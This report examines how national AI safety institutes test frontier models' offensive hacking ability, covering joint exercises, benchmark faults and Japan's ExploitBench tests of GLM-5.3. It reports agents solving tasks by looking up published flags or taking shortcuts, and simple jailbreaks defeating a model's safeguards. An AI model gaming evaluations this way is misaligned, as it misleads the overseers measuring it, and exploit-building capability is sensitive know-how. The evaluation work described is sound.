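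In November the government added another possible source of expertise, a team using AI to test for vulnerabilities. The team is part of a $63 million package described in *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Using a model to find flaws in computer systems is different from measuring the model, but the two jobs need many of the same skills. J-AISI would gain a great deal if some of the team's members could work on its evaluations.

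### Research hosts in Korea, Singapore and Canada

The Korean institute opened in November 2024 within ETRI, a large state-funded laboratory for electronics and communications. It is the only one of the five that a national statute expressly provides for. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute. The Act lists the institute's work as defining and analysing risks, studying safety policy, developing evaluation standards and methods, researching safety technology and standardisation, and cooperating internationally.

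Offensive cyber tests would fit under the work on evaluation methods, but the Act does not mention them. Article 32 gives the main duty to test frontier models to developers whose systems were trained with more than a set amount of computing, not to the institute. These developers must identify, assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the ministry, and the institute supports this work. The institute therefore has a legal reason to understand how such assessments work, but no duty to repeat them.

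Korea's AI safety institute is part of ETRI, a laboratory that can offer it engineers and computing and may be able to hire on more flexible terms than a ministry. KISA, Korea's cyber agency, has experience of real intrusions. Both ETRI and KISA come under the science ministry, so one minister could direct them to work together. This makes an exchange of staff easier to arrange, but it is not evidence that one has taken place.

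Singapore built its institute on an existing research centre. In 2022 the government put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, to work on technologies that let people share data and use AI with confidence. In May 2024 it designated the centre as the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Because the S$50 million predates the institute and paid for more than AI safety, it is not directly comparable with J-AISI's budget or Britain's £100 million.

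The university has no regulatory powers. The government's main partner on AI testing is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, an agency of the digital ministry. The same ministry manages the Cyber Security Agency, which formally belongs to the Prime Minister's Office. Singapore's government is small and these bodies deal with one another often, but a shared ministry is a weaker arrangement than a written agreement that the cyber agency supplies attack scenarios and the institute runs the models.

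Canada's institute belongs directly to a government department. It launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years and does two kinds of work, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Government-directed projects include joint testing with foreign institutes and guidance for developers, users and the public. Outside academics lead the other research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds experts at home and abroad. The National Research Council, the federal government's own research body, also contributes. The institute and Britain also backed the Alignment Project, a fund announced in July 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

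*Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists technical evaluation of advanced models first among the institute's activities. It also mentions ties to Canada's three main AI research centres, Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The institute's own description starts with research and singles out different risks, namely synthetic content, impersonation and fraud, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. Hacking would come under dangerous systems, but the description doesn't make it a priority.

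The academic partners give Canada access to strong machine-learning researchers, who could help with elicitation and the statistics of repeated runs. Knowledge of offensive security is concentrated in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of the country's signals intelligence agency and answers to the defence minister. The AI institute answers to the industry minister, and its page does not list the cyber centre as a partner. Of the five countries, Canada has the greatest institutional separation between its AI institute and its cyber agency.

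### France's federation

The French government announced INESIA in January 2025 as a grouping of existing bodies, without separate legal personality. Its members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer-science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that provides technical analysis to regulators. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises jointly steer it. The secretariat also oversees ANSSI, so of the five countries, France has the closest formal link between its AI institute and its cyber agency.

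ANSSI has protected state information systems since 2009, responds to major attacks, and certifies security products and cloud services, according to *ANSSI*, a profile on the French AI news site ActuIA. It has also worked with its German counterpart on the risks of AI coding assistants. People who do this work know how a well-defended network behaves and how to attack one under controlled conditions. LNE has long experience of measuring products against standards. Together, the members plausibly have most of the skills needed for an offensive cyber test.

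It is less clear who would do the work. A federation has only the staff its members assign, and an ANSSI engineer who spends a month working on a cyber range for AI agents is unavailable for incident response during that time. J-AISI has had difficulties with a similar arrangement, although France's four members and two steering offices should be easier to coordinate than Japan's seventeen participants.

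French institutions also work within the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. INESIA can contribute expertise, but the Commission holds the power to compel developers.

### Reading a headcount or a mandate

An institute's headcount roughly limits the testing it can do. An institute of 30 that also writes standards and industry guides could build a range like Zero Energy only by putting much of its technical staff on the project for months. Running a public benchmark on an open-weight model would be easier, and might take a few capable engineers a few weeks. Small institutes are therefore unlikely to keep building new ranges, but they may still be able to do competent testing on a smaller scale.

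The headcounts are less reliable than they look. J-AISI put the American institute's staff at about 60 on 31 March, and a week later the Cabinet Office, using information from 2024, put it at about 30. Totals can include part-timers, people on loan and administrators, but miss relevant staff in related organisations. The Korean institute's headcount would leave out ETRI's other engineers, and INESIA's would give little information about ANSSI's experts. The useful figure would be the number of people who spend most of their working time building or running offensive cyber tests.

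An institute's budget is an even poorer guide to what it can test. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's slides, J-AISI's 8.8 billion yen would pay for Mythos Preview to attempt The Last Ones more than 130,000 times. The institutes are short of people who can prepare and interpret the runs, and money helps only as fast as they can hire or train them.

A mandate shows what a government wants and whom it will hold responsible. It can help an institute get staff, computing and advice from the cyber agency, and an institute without one may struggle to justify buying a cyber range. But Japan assigned cyber evaluations to J-AISI only three months after its own officials had judged the institute unable to evaluate models. UK AISI has done far more testing without legal power over developers, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that its access to unreleased models had been under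 threat. The founding documents can't show whether an institute's staff could set up a range, connect an agent to it and trust the score, so the evidence has to come from tests they have carried out.

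## What the joint testing exercises did and who did the work

All five institutes have taken part in the Network's joint testing exercises, which offer some evidence of what their staff can do. The Network held three between November 2024 and July 2025, and two of them included cyber tests. UK AISI ran the cyber tests in February 2025 and shared the work with the European Union's AI Office and Australia in July 2025. None of the five countries ran the cyber tests, though each contributed translations, a benchmark, or help with the analysis.

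### The Network and its new name

The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The United States was the first chair. According to slides from Korea AISI, the Korean institute, the chair was undecided from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 until July.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, leaving the word "safety" out of the new name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Britain became the Network's coordinator. US CAISI (2026), which hosted the meeting, said it would keep promoting American interests and rigorous measurement in the Network's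 discussions.

The new name fits the exercises, which have always compared ways of testing and do not judge whether a model is fit for release.

### Two early exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. The benchmarks covered school arithmetic, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages, and none concerned hacking. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is mostly about why the three teams got different scores.

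On the arithmetic problems, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9 per cent and the American team scored it at 96.4. They exchanged code and output logs, and found that their software extracted answers differently and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2 per cent. In reading comprehension, where the teams had written different kinds of prompt, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. So a gap of several points between two institutes can come entirely from the set-up, even on a simple test. Testers can differ in many more ways on a hacking test, because it also involves tools, target machines and budgets.

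The February 2025 exercise, which the Network presented in Paris, was the first to include cyber tests. Most of it tested whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages, and Singapore and Japan led that part. Britain led the cyber part, which used Mistral Large, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

The cyber part used Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles from four hacking competitions, and an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. UK AISI ran each prompt in the French benchmark ten times. It also attempted each Cybench puzzle ten times in English and ten in Korean, for a total of 800 attempts of up to 100 messages each. Japan and South Korea translated the tests, and Singapore, among others, helped with the analysis. Japan also compared Cybench results in Japanese and English. The Japanese results presumably came from J-AISI's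 own testing, since UK AISI's attempts covered only English and Korean.

France's benchmark is a clear example of one of the five countries supplying its own cyber test. Britain ran this private benchmark on a model that anyone could download. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the test was, because the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for either cyber test. The 13,000 prompts were also a different kind of test from having an agent attack a machine.

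In Paris, the cyber teams agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. The main practical finding was that this saved much of the time the 2024 teams had spent reconciling their results.

### Who did what in July 2025

The July 2025 exercise was the Network's largest to date and tested agents in both of its strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the one on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarised the results that month and referred readers to a detailed report, which also has a January 2026 version.

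*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia as running the cyber tests. Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined the analysis, and the two other testing teams also read transcripts. Japan, Singapore and France do not appear in the cyber strand. The United States is not on the list of participants at all, although the testers used its version of Cybench.

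| | Cyber tests, February 2025 | Cyber tests, July 2025 | Fraud and data leaks, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Translated tests; compared Cybench in Japanese and English | No listed role | Translated tasks and judged results in Japanese |
| South Korea | Translated tests | Helped analyse results | Ran its own variations; translated and judged results in Korean |
| Singapore | Gave input and helped with analysis | No listed role | Led the strand and ran the main tests |
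| Canada | No listed role | Helped analyse results | Translated and judged results in Farsi and Telugu |
| France | Supplied a benchmark | No listed role | Contributed tasks; ran its own variation; translated and judged results in French |

Having no role in the cyber strand is weak evidence about a country's skill, because the members divided the work and Singapore was running the fraud strand. In the fraud strand, some of the five showed that they could already run agents. Singapore's staff ran the main tests on their own software, Moonshot. The Korean institute varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, in eleven steps with five runs at each. It also tested six open-weight models of different sizes. France's team ran the whole set on a model it hosted itself, with a redesigned prompt for the AI judge.

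These jobs need some of the skills of a cyber test, such as connecting a model to tools, running it repeatedly and keeping usable logs. But the fraud strand used simulated tools, so an agent that "sent" an email or "transferred" money only triggered a prepared reply. The strand gave the institutes no practice in building the real, working and safely isolated target machines that a hacking test needs.

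Canada and South Korea were more closely involved in the cyber work because they helped analyse the tests, which meant reading what the agents did and working out why they failed. The report does not attribute its cyber chapters to particular institutes, so readers cannot tell how much of the analysis each country did.

Australia's part may be the most useful precedent for a small institute, because it ran cyber tests by bringing in people who already had the skills. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) credits researchers from five outside organisations: the national science agency's Data61, the University of New South Wales, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. The EU AI Office's role matters to France because the office has legal powers over developers there and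 can also run such tests itself, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms.

### How the cyber tests worked

The testers used two open models, called Model E and Model F in the report, and two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. Intercode has 79 tasks in which an agent writes code, runs it, sees the result and tries again. Its flags follow the format of picoCTF, a hacking contest for students, so its puzzles are easier than Cybench's.

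Each model had ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It could use one tool for system commands and another for Python programs. A full pass over both benchmarks took 1,190 attempts per model. The three teams first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups gave consistent results, and then each changed some settings while holding the rest constant. They tried four other temperatures, a limit of 5 million tokens and two other prompts, and removed one kind of tool at a time.

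Almost every component was borrowed. Academic researchers had put together both benchmarks, taking Cybench's puzzles from past hacking competitions. US CAISI had adapted Cybench and built the agents for it. UK AISI supplied Inspect and proposed the code that translated each model's messages and tool calls into a form Inspect could read. This was a sensible way to start, but it meant nobody in the strand had to write a puzzle or design a target network.

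The teams compared the settings using HiBayES, a statistical package from UK AISI. It estimates how much each setting changes the success rate while accounting for differences in difficulty between tasks. Otherwise, a few very easy or very hard tasks could hide the effect of a setting or create the appearance of one.

### What the testers found

The choice of benchmark affected success rates far more than any setting did. In the baseline runs for the prompt comparison, Model E solved 10.5 per cent of Cybench attempts and 67.5 per cent of Intercode attempts. Model F solved 8.2 and 56.5 per cent respectively.

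Cybench was too hard to separate the two models. They differed by about nine solutions in 400 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. Intercode separated them better, although faults in the test machines cast some doubt on that comparison too.

Changing the prompt did not help. Asking Model E to reason step by step lowered its Intercode score from 67.5 to 62.0 per cent, and a differently structured prompt gave 62.8. Neither prompt had a statistically significant effect, and nor did removing a tool. When the testers removed the Python tool, for instance, the models often ran Python through the command line instead. These workarounds raised Model E's token use on Intercode about thirteenfold, so set-ups with similar scores can cost very different amounts to run.

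Temperature affected only Model E, whose score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, even though it tried more distinct commands. The list of key findings and UK AISI's July summary attribute this decline to Model F, but three separate analyses in the full report attribute it to Model E, so the labels in the summaries are almost certainly swapped.

The difference may come from the test settings rather than the models. The testers limited Model F, but not Model E, to choosing from the most likely next words, which dampens the effect of a high temperature. A tester would have to run both models with the same restriction to find out whether Model F is less sensitive to temperature.

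Seah and colleagues estimated the success rate at smaller token budgets without running new tests, by going back over the finished attempts and counting a solution only if the model had found it within the smaller budget. Both models reached the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra solutions. A small institute can save compute with this method, because one set of runs with a large budget gives the results for every smaller budget.

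The two models failed in different ways. Model E hit the token limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, mostly because it kept repeating itself. In 55 per cent of its attempts, its reasoning was nearly the same from one step to the next. Model F usually gave up long before it ran out of tokens. Failed attempts also cost more, averaging 133 messages in the baseline runs compared with 28 for successful ones.

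These findings about budgets come from tests of two open models from 2025. Stronger models make good use of large budgets, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. Seah and colleagues recommend testing several limits with a comparable model and setting the budget above the point where the gains stop. This advice still holds for stronger models, but the figure of 1 million does not.

The uncertainty in the overall score shrank over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so running ten instead of five added little. Five attempts are enough for a benchmark with dozens of tasks, because luck on one task tends to offset luck on another. A single cyber range has no other tasks to average over, so each extra attempt adds more.

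Even on the benchmarks, a single attempt at each task would have been misleading about which tasks a model could solve. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and the same was true of Model E on 39. An institute that wants to know which tasks a model can solve at all should count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds.

### Faults in the test machines

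Some Intercode attempts failed, at least in part, because the test was broken. In task 7 the agent needed a file from the internet, but its virtual machine could not find the address, although the testers could open the file in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that task in all ten attempts. In task 79 the instructions gave a file the wrong name, `encrypt.txt` instead of `encrypt.py`, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

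To see how common such problems were, the teams searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Timeout", "Service unavailable" and "Internal Server Error". They found signs of a fault in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's.

These percentages are rough. A timeout can come from an agent's own slow program, and the search misses faults that produce other messages. An attempt can also contain a fault but fail for a different reason. Both models worked on the same tasks, so the large gap between them must partly come from how they behaved, such as which commands they tried and how they reacted to errors.

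Still, the faults could have changed the comparison. If every failed attempt with a suspected fault would otherwise have succeeded, Model F's Intercode score would rise from about 57 to 74 per cent and Model E's from about 68 to 72, which would erase Model E's eleven-point lead. That assumption is extreme, and the calculation combines scores and fault counts from runs at slightly different temperatures. Seah and colleagues think the affected tasks could still be solved by other routes and that stronger models would probably have found those routes. But if that is right, the faults hurt weaker models more, and a faulty test will exaggerate the gap between weak and strong models.

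An institute that reruns somebody else's test should therefore expect to repair it first. Before testing any model, staff can follow the known solution to each task in their own set-up and confirm that it still produces the flag. After a small trial run, they can look closely at tasks that every model fails every time, since a broken task gives the same results as a very hard one. They then have to decide whether to fix or exclude the broken tasks, and publish which ones they changed.

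Internet access is a particular problem in old benchmarks, because some tasks fail if the agent can't download files, but an agent with a connection can look up the answer. US CAISI found that in at least 0.3 per cent of its logs, agents had solved Cybench tasks by searching for flags and published solutions. It is safer to copy the needed files into the test environment beforehand and keep the connection closed, but this requires someone who understands each task.

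Scoring can also go wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its software had marked correct answers as wrong in its earlier Cybench results. Rerunning a public benchmark is easier than writing a new one, but it still takes technical skill, and an institute that has done it carefully has learned a good deal about testing.

### The limits of the July 2025 exercise

Seah and colleagues describe four limits of their tests. They tested only two openly released models, so the results may not apply to other models, including large closed ones. The confidence intervals remained wide despite ten attempts per task, especially when the analysis divided the results by temperature, tools or prompt. The models took so long to work through both benchmarks that the teams had time to try only two alternative prompts and two tool changes. The AI software that scanned the transcripts missed problems and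 raised false alarms, and the teams had time to use it only on the Intercode baseline.

Anyone can download the benchmarks, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests and compare scores because the models are not named. This is another limit, and an awkward one for an exercise about reproducible methods, though anonymity does help keep attention on the methods rather than on a ranking.

Poor elicitation probably also lowered the scores somewhat. Model F tried to use a tool that did not exist in 33 per cent of its attempts, and in one transcript it wrote that it had repeatedly failed to produce a valid tool call. Malformed calls were not a major cause of failure overall, according to the report. But when a model has trouble using its tools, testers should suspect the connection between model and scaffold before they conclude that the model cannot hack. An institute trying to measure the most Model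 F could do would have spent more time on that connection.

### How current models do on Cybench

The July 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Roughly one attempt in ten succeeded. Other open models of that generation also did poorly, even on a more generous measure that counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, published in 2026, found that Llama 4 Maverick solved 7 of the 40 Cybench tasks by this measure and Qwen3-Coder solved 10.

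Cybench has since become too easy for the best closed models. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 of the 40 tasks, and it succeeded every time. The company concluded that the benchmark is no longer informative enough about frontier models. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small cybersecurity model, reports results over two years on a set of 33 tasks, with up to three attempts per task and a spending limit of $40. The best systems' scores rose from under 20 per cent to over 80 per cent in that time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33 tasks.

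These figures come from different versions of the test. Anthropic left out five tasks because of infrastructure limits. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a ready-made version for UK AISI's software, has 39 tasks because one task's licence prevented its inclusion. The joint exercise used all 40. Two Cybench percentages are comparable only if the testers used the same tasks, counted attempts in the same way and allowed similar budgets.

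A solved puzzle doesn't always mean successful hacking, either. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced how six models obtained their flags. For the median model, only 62 per cent of the flags on Cybench and 64 per cent on Intercode came from working through the attack, and the rest came from shortcuts. The figures for two other sets of puzzles were 81 and 86 per cent. Faulty machines lower a score and shortcuts raise it, so an institute can't assume that the errors in a borrowed test all go in the same direction.

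Cybench is still useful to a new institute, which can check its set-up against the scores many testers have published. Testers can also use it to track the progress of small models by breaking it down into 171 guided steps, as *CT0* does. The strongest comparison model scored 56 per cent on that version. For frontier models, testers have moved on to other benchmarks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes one that the testing firm Irregular released in June, which requires models to run code on remote machines, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network.

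### The 2026 guide

The Network turned some of its experience into a guide, which it completed for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party testers and builds on a longer American document, NIST AI 800-2. The guide covers tests that software scores without a human judging each answer.

Much of its advice would have helped in the joint exercises. For example, the Network recommends starting with small runs and checking that the results look reasonable before paying for a full one. It also recommends that testers keep complete logs and record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact code and every setting. It advises them to compare early results with published scores, since a large gap may mean something is wrong with their copy of the model. The 2024 teams found their arithmetic discrepancy in much the same way.

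The guide also says that testers should always mark answers the same way for every model, but can vary the prompt and settings between models if the aim is to find out the most each one can do. This matters in cyber testing because governments usually want to know the most dangerous performance a model could realistically achieve. Using the same set-up for every model could underrate one that would do better with a different prompt.

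The guide does not explain how to build new tests, interpret results, test safeguards or measure how much a model helps a human. It does not cover agentic tests either, although the Network says that much of the advice applies to them. It refers readers to other publications for scaffolds, agent reliability and the isolation of test machines. An offensive cyber test on a range is an agentic test, so a small institute that followed the guide would still have to learn elsewhere how to run one.

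The gap is a little surprising, because the Network's largest exercise was entirely about agents, and its cyber strand had already produced advice on budgets, settings and broken machines. One likely reason is that ten governments agree more readily on established practice. UK AISI has meanwhile tried to make such testing easier with Inspect Cyber, free software that standardises how testers describe and launch cyber tests. The institute says every new cyber test used to require the same repetitive setup, and differences between teams' code made the tests hard to share.

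The Network has also left open which steps an institute with little money or staff should take first. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which followed the San Diego meeting, lists this among the Network's open questions, and the guide does not settle it. Members have since offered their own answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's INESIA recommends that testers first identify the decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then run light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets, which could help attackers or leak into training data.

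INESIA's approach suits a small institute testing hacking skills. A public benchmark that still separates the models may be enough for a cyber agency that only needs to know whether a new open-weight model is far ahead of the last one. But an agency that has to decide whether companies should expect fully automated break-ins needs a cyber range.

The cyber tests in the Network's three published exercises all consisted of puzzles or prompts, and none used a cyber range. UK AISI mentioned no further joint test in its account of the Seoul meeting, and members said their next step was more guidance, particularly on agents. The assessment of Kimi K3, published about two weeks later, did use a range, The Last Ones, but only Britain and the United States carried it out.

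## Tests that Japan and Korea have run themselves

In April 2026 Japanese officials wrote that J-AISI had been unable to evaluate models itself. By the end of October it had published two hacking tests, the second of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that other testers had already found unusually good at attacks. South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 models by August, but none before release. Its tests covered offensive cyber ability.

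### What J-AISI's earlier tools measured

J-AISI, which signs its publications "AISI Japan", issued one guide to evaluating AI systems and another to red-teaming them in September 2024. According to slides that Japan's Cabinet Office published in March 2025, the target of red-teaming is the AI system itself. A shop that followed the red-teaming guide might learn that customers could trick its chatbot into revealing other people's orders, but it would not learn whether the model behind it could break into a network.

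J-AISI updated both guides in March 2025. That October, it surveyed concrete threats from AI systems to prepare further revisions, as described in AISI Japan's *「AIセーフティに関する具体的な影響の調査報告書」の公開*. Version 1.20 of the evaluation guide followed on 7 July 2026. Its summary, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026), lists the misuse of AI systems and inaccurate output among the reasons for the guide.

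The institute's evaluation software, aisev, is nearer to a test of models. An April study report on it (AISI Japan, 2026) lists AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks among the problems that have made evaluation necessary. But the report defines security as protecting AI systems from their own vulnerabilities and from outside attack. A check for harmful output, like the one NEC and other contractors built for J-AISI, can show whether a model will write an attack program. Testers have to run the program against a target to find out whether it works, as J-AISI did in October.

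### An October result that was already out of date

J-AISI used ExploitBench for both October tests. The benchmark, by Lee and Brumley, has 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. It comes from Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and UK AISI and CAISI had used it on Kimi K3 in July.

The 2 October note compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent to open-weight models when it ran the test. The fullest news account of both tests is 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

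By then Z.ai had a much stronger model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. US CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. J-AISI's note on the older model came out three days later.

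US CAISI had also already assessed the older model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. J-AISI recognised that the gap it had measured might not last. After reports that Z.ai's new model had stronger attack abilities, the institute repeated the test on it and published a short note and a detailed report on 30 October.

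### A score of 0.61 and what was wrong with it

In ExploitBench, the model decides when to submit its exploit to a grading tool, which runs it and checks what it achieved. The results fall into five tiers, from T5, the lowest, to T1. A model reaches T1 if it controls which instruction the program runs next or achieves arbitrary code execution, which earns the full 16 points. J-AISI usually gave each model one attempt per task and capped the attempt at 300 turns, as Lee and Brumley had done.

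At first, GLM-5.3 did much worse than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. It averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, and earned points on 9 tasks, compared with 37.

J-AISI then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, and had called it only 19 times in all. Exploits earn points only if they are submitted through that tool. The model earned points on all nine tasks where it did submit something, which suggests that its hacking skill was not the problem. The logs contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 per cent of its turns.

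The fault was probably in the scaffold. A model like GLM-5.3 writes out its reasoning before it acts but keeps no memory between requests, so in a long task the scaffold has to send the earlier reasoning back each time. Otherwise the model receives its previous commands and their results but not the plan behind them.

J-AISI changed three settings together so that the scaffold sent past reasoning back with the next input, kept the reasoning it received in the running record, and explicitly stated that the model was in reasoning mode. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and GLM-5.3 submitted something on every task. J-AISI reran GLM-5.2 with the new settings, which raised its average from 2.80 to 3.37.

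| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks reaching T1 | Tasks reaching T3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 (52.1%) | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 (32.6%) | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 (21.0%) | 0 | 5 |

Seven of GLM-5.3's eight T1 results were arbitrary code execution. In the eighth, the model controlled which instruction ran next but did not run its own code.

The repair is the best evidence so far of J-AISI's skill. The institute noticed an implausible score, found the cause in the logs, and published the corrected figure along with the wrong one, 0.61, which many testers would have left out. The same model scored nearly 14 times as much after changes unrelated to hacking, so a standard benchmark can badly mislead a tester who doesn't read the logs.

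J-AISI changed the three settings together, so it could not tell how much each one mattered. Each setting can be on or off, which makes eight combinations, and J-AISI had run two. Running the other six would cost about $4,000 if each cost as much as the corrected run. That would be worth paying if the institute expects to test many models of this kind, because the next one might be sensitive to a different setting.

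### How firm the scores are

J-AISI ran the model only once on each task, so the result partly reflects chance. If the tasks are independent, seven cases of arbitrary code execution in 41 attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 32 per cent for the model's success rate.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a larger test by Anthropic, in which the model made 410 attempts on the same benchmark, ten per task. It built a complete exploit in 50 of them, or 12 per cent, while Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. At the 12 per cent rate, a single pass through the 41 tasks would produce about five complete exploits, so J-AISI's seven is an ordinary result.

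The gap between the two GLM models is much more certain than either model's score. If they had been equally likely to reach T1, all eight T1 results would have gone to the same model less than 1 per cent of the time. GLM-5.3 also did better across almost the whole benchmark. Even without the seven complete exploits, it averaged about 6.8 points on the other 34 tasks, twice GLM-5.2's average on the full set.

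GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain, and not only because of sampling error. Opus 4.8 has the same score, 5.22, in both notes, so J-AISI apparently did not rerun it with the corrected settings. Opus 4.8's safeguards could also have lowered its score if J-AISI used Anthropic's ordinary public service. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Still, Opus 4.8 may have refused some of J-AISI's tasks while GLM-5.3 attempted them all.

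J-AISI's score for GLM-5.3 agrees well with those from Z.ai and US CAISI. J-AISI's was 52.1 per cent, and Z.ai's own was 54.4 per cent, or about 8.70 points. US CAISI's was about 9.8 points, but it kept the best of three attempts at each task, which should give a higher score. A model that has a one in eight chance of exploiting a flaw on each attempt has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

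When Z.ai announced its scores, Baptista and Chen noted for Reuters that nobody had independently verified them. J-AISI's test provides some verification from a public body with no model to sell. Its agreement with Z.ai is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because J-AISI looked for faults after getting a score that was far too low, and might not have searched as hard if the score had been somewhat too high. But 32 tasks without a submission would have clearly indicated a problem even without other scores to compare with. Testers of an unreleased model, who have no published score to check against, would have to rely on signs like that.

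### Did the ability to write exploits more than double?

According to a headline in 日本時事新聞, GLM-5.3's attack-code ability is more than twice that of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. J-AISI's corrected scores support this, at 8.34 for GLM-5.3 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2, a factor of about 2.5. Z.ai's own figures, listed in *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity* (Jessie, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, are 54.4 per cent and 24.4 per cent, a factor of 2.2. UK AISI and US CAISI had also put GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent in July, slightly above J-AISI's 21 per cent.

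The average score more than doubled, but this doesn't necessarily mean that ability doubled, because the 16 points are a checklist and the later ones are much harder to earn than the first few. The size of the increase depends heavily on which part of the scale is used. The number of tasks on which the model reached at least the middle tier rose about sixfold, from 5 to 31, and the number on which it reached the top rose from 0 to 8.

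The model's hacking skills improved by different amounts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can review code, identify flaws and confirm that they are real, Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 77.2 per cent for GLM-5.2. The large improvement was in turning a known flaw into a working attack. This is more worrying for defenders, because a published flaw is dangerous mainly once somebody has a working exploit for it.

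### What the test leaves out

J-AISI ran V8 in a test environment, without the rest of the browser. A real browser has other protections, including a sandbox that confines the engine, so an exploit that works against V8 alone may not get past them. J-AISI warns readers not to infer that GLM-5.3 can take over a browser or a computer.

The flaws were also old, and analyses, patches and exploits for them are public. GLM-5.3 may have seen some of these in training, so J-AISI could not tell whether the model worked out its attacks or remembered them. The test does not measure whether the model can find unknown flaws.

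Anthropic has tested some of this. One of its researchers gave GLM-5.3 a day to look for flaws in a copy of a widely used browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. According to Vonk, the model found several unknown bugs in the JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that reads files from the visitor's computer. This was one session with one browser, and Anthropic competes with the model's developer. But the result means that J-AISI's cautions limit what its own test can prove and are no reason to think the model harmless in practice.

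J-AISI's third caution is that the grading tool confirms only that the submitted code did something it should not have been able to do, not that it used the flaw the task was about. To connect a success with a particular entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, someone has to compare the task, the code and the log. The institute also warns that a failure under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks the ability, because users can change its instructions, tools and methods as they like.

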